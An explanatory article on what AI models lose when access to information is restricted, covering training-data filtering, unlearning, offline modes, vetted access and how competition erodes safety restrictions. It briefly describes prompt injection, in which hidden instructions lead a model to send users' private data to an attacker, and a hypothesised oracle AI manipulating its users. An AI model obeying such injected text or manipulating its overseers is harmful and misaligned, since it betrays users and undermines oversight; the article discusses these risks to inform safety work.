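# What AI systems lose when their access to information is restricted

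## What is restricted, and how the loss is measured

An AI language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its information in two ways. During training, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and it retains much of what that text contains. While it works, it can also take in new material by searching the web, opening files or running programs. Developers limit both by leaving some text out of the training data, trying to remove things a finished model has learned, and cutting models off from the internet. These restrictions can lower the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, leaks private data or damages a computer system, but they can also make the model less useful. The size of that loss is disputed, partly because the measured loss from the same restriction can be small or large depending on the measure used.

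### Three places to cut

The first place to restrict information is the training text. Data filtering removes chosen material before pretraining, the longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large part of the public internet. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A classifier (a small model that sorts text) scored every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest. They feared that such information could help people with only basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. According to model documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*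 (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data of a model that anyone can download. A developer may also filter for copyright reasons, leaving out novels or newspaper articles that it has no licence to use.

The second place to restrict information is the trained model. Suppose a finished model can recite a novel whose publisher objects, or a private person's home address. Retraining it without that text would cost about as much as the original training, so the developer may try to alter the existing model instead, which is called unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) explains one well-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. The method trains the model a little further to push those numbers towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted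 subject, while keeping them as they were on other text. When Rathi and Radford tried it on medicine, they used medical papers as the unwanted text and old books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, as the other text.

One method is a hybrid of filtering and unlearning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of the network for one subject, so that training on text about that subject changed only that part. After training, they set its weights to zero. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this lets a developer produce one model with the ability, for trusted users, and one without it.

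The third place is the working environment, meaning the search engine, other tools and network connection that a model has during a task. An everyday example is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI (2026) presents in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* as a defence against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them, for instance by sending the user's private data to the attacker's site. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no requests to live sites. OpenAI also turns off Agent Mode, in which the model carries out tasks on the web, and Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many pages. On its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI acknowledges that users lose useful features and that search results may be missing or out of date. Codex, OpenAI's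 coding assistant, has a separate control that lets developers limit network access to an allowlist of named sites.

Reasons to cut the connection include preventing leaks and preventing harm to other people's systems. Anthropic (2026) states in its model reports that it raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

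Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter the models' answers. These safeguards block the use of information without removing it.

### Capability cost

Capability cost is the fall in a model's measured usefulness when a restriction applies and everything else stays the same:

capability cost = score with access − score without access

Both scores have to come from the same model, on the same tasks, with the same budget, whether that is measured in attempts, computing or money. Unequal budgets can make the loss look smaller or larger than it is. For example, a model that has no search engine but an hour to reason may score as well as one that searched for a minute.

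In a hypothetical case, a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly with web search and 45% without it. The restriction lowers its accuracy by 15 percentage points, which is a quarter of its correct answers. If all its other answers are wrong, its error rate rises from 40% to 55%, an increase of more than a third. All three figures are correct, but a user who has to catch the errors will probably care most about the last.

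The error figure changes if the model is allowed to decline to answer. Anthropic runs a closed-book test, with factual questions on 41 subjects and no online lookup, and counts declined questions separately from mistakes. Its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model gave more correct answers than the version before it, but also made slightly more mistakes. On such a test, a restriction can turn a correct answer into "I don't know", which does less damage than a confident mistake.

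Multiple-choice tests need a further correction, because a model that has learned nothing still scores 25% when there are four options. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the score above chance survived the filtering:

share preserved = (score with filtering − chance) ÷ (score without filtering − chance)

Their filter lowered the score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 points, or 9% of the original score. The researchers report a 33% drop because they count only the points above chance, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8. Subtracting chance is sound, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors when scores are close to chance. Each score had a margin of error of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the drop would be 25% or 41%.

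Filtering produces a second model, so "the same model" can't be taken literally here. The nearest equivalent is two models of the same design trained on the same amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained every model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), repeating a small part of the filtered text to reach that total. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered text from a larger pool. Matching the amount of text isolates the effect of what the missing text contained. It leaves out the effect of having less text, which a developer with no spare material would also face.

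A loss can also be expressed as the extra computing needed to make up for it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggests this in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where a "tax" is any extra burden that comes from making a model safer. If the safer model scores lower, the tax is measured as the extra computing it needs while answering to regain the old score. A model that must write two answers every time and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives 40% for a model that must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the three extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%. The tax can also be negative, since safety training has sometimes raised scores.

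### Forget sets and retain sets

Filtering and unlearning are meant to lower some scores, so researchers use two groups of tests. The forget set covers what the restricted model should do badly, and the retain set covers what it should do as well as before.

O'Brien and colleagues built their forget set from a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. Their retain set included 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge. They tested high-school and college biology separately because a filter aimed at dangerous biology is most likely to do accidental damage there.

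Researchers choose which knowledge to restrict. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. They chose virology, medical devices and neurological disorders as topics to forget, and psychiatry, public health and pregnancy as topics to retain. The same method would have produced different losses if they had divided the topics differently.

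A drop in performance on the retain set is clearly a loss. The drop on the forget set is intended, but it also harms anyone with a legitimate need for that knowledge. Much of virology, for example, is dual-use knowledge, useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers. A vaccine researcher may therefore have lost a good deal even if a laboratory reports no loss on its retain set.

### Weighting by use

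Most published results are averages over a test, and in an average each type of task counts according to how many questions the test's makers happened to write. Users have other proportions. A better figure weights the loss on each type of task by the share of use that it makes up:

weighted cost = (share of task 1 × loss on task 1) + (share of task 2 × loss on task 2) + …

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 80% of everything people ask of it. A restriction cuts its success on one type of task from 80% to 20% and doesn't affect the rest. If that type makes up 5% of use, the weighted loss is 0.05 × 60, or 3 points, which lowers the overall score to 77%. On many tests a 3-point change is hard to tell from noise, but the model now fails 80% of the time for people who use it for that task.

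Each task's share of use differs greatly between products. Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, whereas The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts coding at 35% of Claude use in February 2026. A 60-point loss on programming, weighted by these shares, would come to 2.5 points for ChatGPT and 21 for Claude. Shares also change over time. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use, which by itself would increase the loss from restricting search.

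Weighting has two weaknesses of its own. First, nearly every task is rare if it is defined narrowly enough. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks together made up 19% of the traffic on Claude's website. Every other task therefore had a share of at most 1.9%, so a restriction that ruined one of them would hardly change the mean. Second, people stop asking for what a product cannot do, so shares measured after a restriction has been in force for a while will understate the demand for whatever it took away.

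A weighted average is still useful to a company that wants to know how its product will perform overall, but a report should list the separate losses next to it.

### Compute slowdown

Small research models tend to do no better than chance on hard questions, whatever text they were trained on, so their question scores are of little use. Researchers instead measure loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, so lower is better. Most people can't tell whether a rise in loss from 2.05 to 3.20 is large, so researchers convert it to compute slowdown, which is how many times as much computing a filtered model needed as an unfiltered one to reach the same loss on a subject.

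Computing here means the total arithmetic of a training run, C. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens the model is trained on. Shilov and colleagues trained one of their models, which had 64 million parameters, on 1.2 billion tokens. By this formula, that took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

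The method has four steps, shown here with invented numbers.

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and measure the loss of each on text about the filtered subject. Say that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computing give losses of 4.00, 3.20, 2.56 and 2.05.
2. Plot loss against computing, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and join the points. This is the baseline curve.
3. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same text. Say it used 1,000 units and has a loss of 3.20. On the baseline curve that loss belongs to a model of 10 units.
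4. Divide the computing the filtered model used by the computing found on the curve. The slowdown is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100 times.

Rathi and Radford followed this procedure with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In their appendix they give the reciprocal of the slowdown, so a slowdown of 100 appears as 0.01. Their headline figure, a slowdown of over 7,000 times on medicine for their largest model, is in the form used here.

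The same steps applied to the retain set measure how much general capability is lost. Suppose the filtered model in the example has a loss of 2.10 on general text, and the unfiltered models follow the same curve on that text. The filtered model then matches a baseline trained with about 780 units. Since the developer used 1,000 units, the slowdown is about 1.3.

Slowdown figures are often startlingly large, and the shape of the curve explains why. Loss falls slowly as computing grows, roughly as a power law, L = kC^(−α), with a small exponent α. Write L_f for the filtered model's loss and L_u for the loss of an unfiltered model that used the same computing. The formula for the curve then gives

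slowdown = (L_f ÷ L_u)^(1/α)

In the invented series, α is about 0.097, so the ratio of the losses is raised to roughly the tenth power. A 10% higher loss therefore means a slowdown by a factor of 2.7.

For the same reason, small errors in the curve become large errors in the slowdown. The risk is greatest when the filtered model does worse than the smallest unfiltered one, because the researcher then has to extend the curve beyond the measured points. Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Rathi and Radford's filtering method acts directly on the quantity that loss measures, so they also tested their largest models on multiple-choice and open-ended medical questions.

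### How restrictions interact

So far we have considered each restriction separately. In practice, a model may have filtered training data and a search engine, or neither, and the loss from one restriction depends on whether the other is in place. Measuring this requires testing all four combinations: filtered or unfiltered data, each with and without search. The numbers in this table are invented.

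| | Without search | With search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Filtered model | 35% | 76% | 41 points |
| Cost of filtering | 25 points | 4 points | |

In the table, filtering lowers the score by 25 points without search but by only 4 with it, because the filtered model can look up most of what it never learned. Whether a laboratory judges the loss from filtering to be large or small therefore depends on whether it tests with search. Adding up separately measured losses is also unreliable. Compared with the unfiltered model with search, filtering alone lowers the score by 4 points and removing search alone lowers it by 20, but doing both lowers it by 45, not 24.

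O'Brien and colleagues tested this pattern experimentally. They had a Claude model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then put the questions to filtered and unfiltered models, first closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well once they had the abstract. This is a weakness for safety, because whoever supplies the text also supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for it, since a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users.

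However, their open-book test was easier than search because it gave the model the right passage. A model with a search engine has to think of a query and tell good sources from bad ones, and both may require some of the knowledge that the filter removed. If so, search would recover less than an open-book test suggests. Search can also inflate a score, because the model may find the test's answers online.

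### Costs outside the score

Test results don't measure money, delay or staff time. Leike counts these as two further taxes, on development and on time to deployment. He roughly guesses that turning OpenAI's early model GPT-3 into the better-behaved InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

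Filtering takes much less computing than training. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing that training took, and the whole filtering run lasted a day and a half on 80 processors. Labels are the expensive part, since experts have to decide what counts as dangerous before any classifier can learn it. The questions and documents for the weapons-related test used in *Deep Ignorance* cost more than $200,000, according to the test's developers. Classifiers that use little computing also discard harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

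Restrictions on the working environment leave much of the work to the customer. An administrator who turns on Lockdown Mode for a company has to decide which connected apps, and which actions within them, are still safe enough to allow.

Restrictions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A user can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, but a developer who wants to undo a data filter has to train the model further on the missing text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker.

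## The view that well-aimed restrictions cost little

Some researchers think that a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model with little loss to almost everyone who uses it. O'Brien and colleagues argue this for models that anyone can download, and Rathi and Radford for language models generally. The argument, which also draws on other researchers' work on who should have access, is that dangerous knowledge is a small part of what a model learns and most users never ask for it. On this view, a developer can find that knowledge in the training text and remove it cheaply. A model that never learned something is safer than one trained to refuse, because there is nothing for an attacker to recover. The few people who need the knowledge for their work can still get it once the developer has checked who they are.

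All five claims are empirical, and evidence could overturn any of them. If the last one were false, a developer would also face the moral question of whether it is fair to impose a large loss on a few specialists to lower the risk to everyone.

### A small part of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues screened more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 terms typical of weapons-related biology. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training passed. The other 8% overstates the dangerous share, since words like "pathogen" also appear in harmless text. In the final stage of training, the list alone removed 9.4% of documents. Using a classifier to recheck the flagged documents reduced that share to 5%.

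Removing a small share of the text does little harm only if the rest of the model's knowledge doesn't depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of facts but not of tendencies. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to understand such behaviour to avoid it. A model can be rude without any precise knowledge, but the details of how to modify a virus come from a few documents. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work for scientific and engineering knowledge but may not work for a model's manners or motives.

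The claim would be wrong if models could work out the missing facts from the general science they keep, or learn them from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French sentences in them, which is one reason they filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They still call filtering "a blunt instrument", because their classifier looks for text about a subject, which may not be the text that makes a model good at it.

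### How many users need it

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, roughly estimated how often people ask Claude about the biology of pathogens. Wybitul searched the topic names in a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from Claude's free and Pro versions for fragments such as "virus", "immune" and "patho". The matching topics made up 0.85% of the conversations, and a similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%. By this estimate, even a restriction that ruined every conversation about pathogens would lower Claude's overall success rate by less than one percentage point.

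The search terms were broad ("neuro" was one of them), so the true share may be lower. But the data excluded companies that build Claude into their own software, and a drug company is more likely to be one of those than to use the free website. The estimate also covers only biology, and the share for computer security would probably be higher, because ordinary programming includes looking for flaws in programs. If a large share of paying customers needed the restricted knowledge, this step of the argument would fail, even if few free users needed it.

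### Finding it cheaply

Running a filter takes little computing, but whether filtering has few drawbacks also depends on how accurately the filter sorts the text. Of the six kinds of classifier that Chen and colleagues tried, a large Claude model with written instructions did best on their labelled test documents. But when they added it as a second check on their main filter, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real training text. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether the filter works, which takes far more computing than running the filter.

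Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels and found that even a few more mistakes made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless material from what remains. But Rathi and Radford also found that stricter filters made the models worse in general. Removal therefore does little harm to a model only where a classifier can find the dangerous text without taking out much else. Scores on unrelated subjects barely moved in the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by O'Brien and colleagues, but the result could differ for a larger model or a subject whose dangerous text is harder to separate from the rest.

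Developers' behavior is some evidence that they find the losses acceptable. OpenAI reused the weapons filters from GPT-4o, a commercial model, for its downloadable gpt-oss models. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). A company would be unlikely to do this if it expected its products to become much worse. But O'Brien and colleagues complain that no large developer has published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

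### Ignorance and refusal

O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier paper that compares the kind of training used to teach refusal to a thin wrapper around abilities that stay intact. Anyone who has downloaded the model can remove the wrapper with a little further training. But if the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after initial training.

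O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding text to train on, since assembling a good collection of truly dangerous material would take money and expert help. If such collections became easy to get, or if models needed only a few examples, keeping a model ignorant would lose most of its advantage over training it to refuse.

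The proponents themselves take the second possibility seriously. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models large enough to learn from the few samples a filter misses. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

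Durability also matters less for a model that stays on a company's own servers, because outsiders can't freely alter it and the company can screen questions and answers. Filtering is then one of several protections, so it adds less benefit to offset what the model loses.

### Giving the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues would return the knowledge through a database available only for trusted users. This works only for models on the company's servers, because anyone who has downloaded a model can supply whatever text they like. It would probably also work better for looking up facts than for solving problems that require a broad understanding of the field.

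Rathi and Radford instead propose training a filtered model for the public, then training it further on the missing text to make a complete model for approved users. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn a subject less well when they train on it this late, so approved users might get a model that is weaker in that subject than one trained without the filter.

Training separate models also becomes expensive when there are several sensitive subjects, because each combination needs its own model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that provides every combination from a single training run.

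1. The developer adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network.
2. When the model reads a batch of virology papers, the virology module always learns from it. The rest of the network learns from only some of these batches, about half in their main experiment.
3. When the model reads general text, the main network learns as usual. Now and then the developer switches on a random module as well, so that the network learns to work with or without it.
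4. After training, the company switches off the modules for any subject that a given user has no permission to see.

With four subjects, this gives 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model. Roland and colleagues tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The model did about as well as separately filtered models at both keeping the intended subjects and losing the others.

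GRAM had a clear advantage when the labels were incomplete. The researchers labelled only half of the training text, then compared each restricted model with an unrestricted one on predicting text about the removed subjects. The unrestricted model matched the ordinarily filtered model 85% of the way through its training, and the GRAM model 60% of the way through. GRAM probably did better because a module that already specialises in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Even at 60%, the model had still learned a good deal that helped it predict this text. Some of that must be ordinary English, which helps a model predict text on any subject, and the figure for removed subjects fell as the researchers trained larger models, up to 5 billion parameters.

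Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on GRAM, has not used it in any Claude model or tested it on any of the largest models. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. That would undermine the whole argument, because there would be no small, separate part to remove or restore.

### Who bears the loss

The main objection to targeted restriction is that the people who lose most are biologists, doctors and security staff with good reasons to ask. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions that Benchling uses Claude to help scientists structure their data, and that Biomni uses it to speed up the analysis of biological data. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter does most of its damage in chemistry and biology, the fields these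 users work in. A filter on the wrong subject could also make a model useless to a doctor. One of Rathi and Radford's models, trained without medical text, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Wybitul proposes checking the person as well as the question. A vaccine designer needs to know which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, and so does someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Both would ask the same question, so no filter on the text can tell them apart. Wybitul would have the company refuse such questions by default and answer them for users who have proved who they are. For moderately risky topics, an identity check would be enough, at a one-off cost of less than $2 per user. For the riskiest topics, the user would need an official biosafety certificate.

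If a company asks for proof only where it would otherwise have refused, no legitimate user is worse off. If it instead puts a check on knowledge that used to be open, users lose time, and they lose privacy because the company can link their questions to their real names. Wybitul thinks this is acceptable for pathogens because the checks would affect 0.85% of queries, which is comparable to the roughly 0.5% that an existing safety system refuses by mistake. But unlike mistaken refusals, which can affect anyone, the checks would repeatedly affect the same small group of people.

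### Trusted access in practice

OpenAI already runs programmes of this kind for biology. Its help page for one of them, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme gives a less restricted version of OpenAI's services to select institutions that have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a tier in which vetted organisations use the company's main models after giving details of themselves and what they plan to do.

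OpenAI places separate access restrictions on GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. In May 2026, it began sponsoring access for vetted outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness and offered federal agencies early access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that those who defend against biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats.

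These programmes show that a large company can put vetted access into practice, but they are weaker evidence that vetted access makes up for the loss. The two research programmes admit organisations, so a student working alone or a retired virologist would probably have to use the restricted model. A small laboratory may have no service agreement, or nobody with the time to apply. Wybitul concedes that certificates which exist only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, and suggests that companies approve these researchers by hand until something better exists. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello whose two basic principles are fair access for legitimate researchers and checks that match the risk. Figures on how many applicants a company turns away, and how long the others wait, would be better evidence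 of the loss than any statement of principle.

The research programmes also appear to relax the safeguards around models that already have the knowledge. Restoring knowledge that a filter has removed from the training data is harder. GPT-Rosalind is closer to the two-model arrangement that Rathi and Radford have in mind.

### Narrow topics only

The argument for well-aimed restrictions doesn't apply to cutting a model off from the web or from a whole class of tools. Looking things up accounts for about a quarter of ChatGPT use, so the need is common. A live connection gives the model both harmless and harmful pages, and nobody can sort them all in advance. Vetting users would help little, because almost all of them would qualify for access.

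Web access also weakens the case for filtering, since a model with a search engine can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model then adds little to the danger, because the user could have run the same search without it. This is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine them into a plan, which a person without training could not do. A developer worried about such agents would also have to limit what the model can look up on the filtered subject, and separately measure what the model loses as a result.

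## The view that competition will undo costly restrictions

If a developer cuts its model off from the web, or has a person approve everything the model does, far more users will notice than would notice some missing virology papers, and a rival without the restriction can offer them a better product. Some writers conclude that such restrictions won't last, because developers who keep them will lose business to those who don't. They developed this argument mainly in the 2010s, with much more powerful AI in mind than anything that existed then. Because the argument is about incentives, it also applies to a chatbot without a search engine.

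### Systems that only answer questions

One drastic way to restrict a working system is to let it only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call such a system an Oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They saw no strong reason why AI should stop at human ability, and they feared that a system far beyond it would steer the future towards whatever flawed goals it had. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than researchers expected, so the three looked at confinement instead. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

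The danger remains because an oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives examples, which Gwern Branwen recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or bring about changes that make the world simpler to predict. People can protect themselves to some extent by checking the answers. Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to verify, and for others people can carefully check a random sample.

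The owner of a perfectly secure box might still choose to open it, and the box would not restrain a competitor who doesn't use one. Bostrom also thought that a working oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. If so, the operator's rivals would hurry to build something at least as useful.

### Tools and agents

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, who later helped originate the kind of safety policy that Anthropic adopted, proposed building AI as "tools" rather than agents, which is a milder restriction. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows the user its reasoning and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. He expected that developers could build most AI this way, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer.

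Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to win anyway. One is economic. A person who has to approve each step slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the system improves. Suppose a model spends 50 minutes on a task and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Dropping the check would save a sixth of the time. If the model becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 30 seconds, and dropping the check would save 95% of the time. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. A restriction that has little effect today may therefore have a large one in a few years, even if nobody changes it.

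The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors were increasingly deciding games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that the freedom to act makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose what to read, how long to work on a problem and which outside resources to use will learn more from the same effort. Gwern cites a simple problem in which a system needs around 1/ε random examples to reach an error of ε, but only around log(1/ε) if it chooses them itself. For example, a program might have to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With random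 examples, it needs about 1,000 to get within a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only about 10.

A larger example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became better than any human only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the records didn't contain.

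Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can't be worse than a tool. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever the tool does, and sometimes it can do more. If so, a restriction would never make a system more capable. As Gwern acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting helps. A real model may search when it doesn't need to and believe a bad page, so researchers still have to measure how a restriction affects any particular task.

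Most of Gwern's examples don't need an open network, either. A system can choose its training examples or think for longer while running entirely on the developer's own computers. Reading widely requires many documents, but stored copies may be enough for much of it, and none of it requires the ability to log in, buy things or post messages. This second argument is therefore much stronger against restricting what a system can read than against restricting what it can do. Gwern also links to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which takes the opposite view that tools for narrow fields will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

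The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to turn their models into agents because users want it and it makes business sense. But some restrictions remained after agents arrived. OpenAI's Codex, an agent, still comes with an optional allowlist. Gwern had conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there".

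### The safety tax

Neither of Gwern's arguments gives a size for the disadvantage that would make a restriction collapse. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, supplies a rough one in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. Christiano describes a system by two numbers. Efficiency compares its cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same job, so a system that costs twice as much is 50% efficient. Safety is the share of the system's output that goes to its user's purposes and not to some other end. In the simplest version, the user gets the product of the two:

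user's gain = efficiency × safety

A fully safe system with 90% efficiency gives its user 90% of the possible output. A fully efficient system that diverts a fifth of its output gives its user 80%, so a self-interested user would choose the safe one. If the safe system were only 10% efficient, almost everyone would choose the other.

Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but probably can't handle a tenfold gap. This judgement isn't based on data. The reasoning is that people who invest in the more productive systems can reinvest what they earn, so a large gap compounds. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the investors' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 over a decade, which corresponds roughly to growth of 40% to 100% a year.

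The effects of limiting the agents that a laboratory uses for its own research might compound like this, because slower research this year means a weaker model next year. The effects of the lack of a search engine in a consumer chatbot would rarely do so.

Christiano later called the gap the alignment tax, or safety tax, which Leike divides into three parts. The LessWrong entry *Alignment tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer has no reason to release the unsafe version, while with the maximum tax, making the system safe makes it useless, so the developer has to choose between an unsafe system and none.

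Between the extremes, Christiano sees two things to work on. Persuasion or agreements can make people more willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. His *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* requires a safe method to bring as little overhead, lost performance or restriction as possible. On this view, researchers who want a restriction to last should spend much of their effort on reducing its tax.

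### A decision rule

The argument becomes easier to test as a comparison of costs. A developer that cares only about its own interests keeps a restriction when

harm avoided for itself + penalty escaped > value lost + customers lost to rivals

"Value lost" is the income the developer loses because its product is less useful, even if it has no rivals. "Customers lost to rivals" is the further income it loses when people switch. The penalty is whatever a regulator would charge for lifting the restriction.

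The table applies the rule to three restrictions, with invented figures in millions of dollars a year for each developer. For simplicity, each restriction prevents the same $100 million of expected harm a year, of which $20 million would fall on the developer and $80 million on outsiders. The example assumes there is no penalty. When all the developers act together, none of them loses customers to a rival, so the term for lost customers is zero.

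| Restriction | Value lost | Customers lost to rivals | One developer alone | All developers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on one narrow topic | 2 | 3 | 20 > 5: keeps it | 20 > 2: keep it |
| Stored web pages only | 10 | 15 | 20 < 25: lifts it | 20 > 10: keep it |
| No web access at all | 60 | 90 | 20 < 150: lifts it | 20 < 60: lift it |

Competition changes the decision only for the restriction on stored web pages. Each developer would be better off if they all kept that restriction, but would do better to drop it than to be the only one keeping it. An agreement to keep it would also be fragile. A developer that broke the agreement while the others kept to it would regain $10 million in value and do itself $20 million in harm, but it might also win $15 million in customers, which would leave it with a profit of $5 million.

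The ban on web access fails even without competition, because four fifths of the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision. Krueger (2023) argues more generally in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety is expensive and a common good, so developers have too little incentive to pay for it.

The ban might still do more harm than good, because the table counts only the developers' income and their users would lose something too. If each developer's users lost more than $40 million a year on top of the developer's $60 million, lifting the ban would be the right decision.

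How many customers a company loses by restricting its AI's access to information depends on how easily they can switch. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites the investor Mary Meeker's view that general-purpose models are converging in ability and becoming like commodities, with rivals quickly copying any innovation. If she is right, a small disadvantage could lead many customers to switch. But the same article describes a market dominated by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than many can.

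A company can see lost sales in its accounts every quarter, but it has to estimate the harm it avoided, which may be a small chance of a disaster. Managers who trust only the accounts will lift restrictions that they should keep under the rule.

### What could keep a restriction in place

Each of the usual replies to the competition argument changes one of the terms in the rule.

Liability makes developers pay for harm to outsiders. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Korinek and Balwit distinguish a system that serves its operator from one that also takes account of its effects on everyone else. They argue that the second needs governance, which includes enforcing existing norms on developers and operators. In the example, liability for just over 6% of the outside harm would be enough for one developer to keep the restriction to stored pages. Even full liability would not be enough for one developer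 to give up web access alone, because it would lose $150 million by doing so and its own share of the harm would be only $100 million. If all developers acted together, liability for just over half of the outside harm would be enough for them to give up web access.

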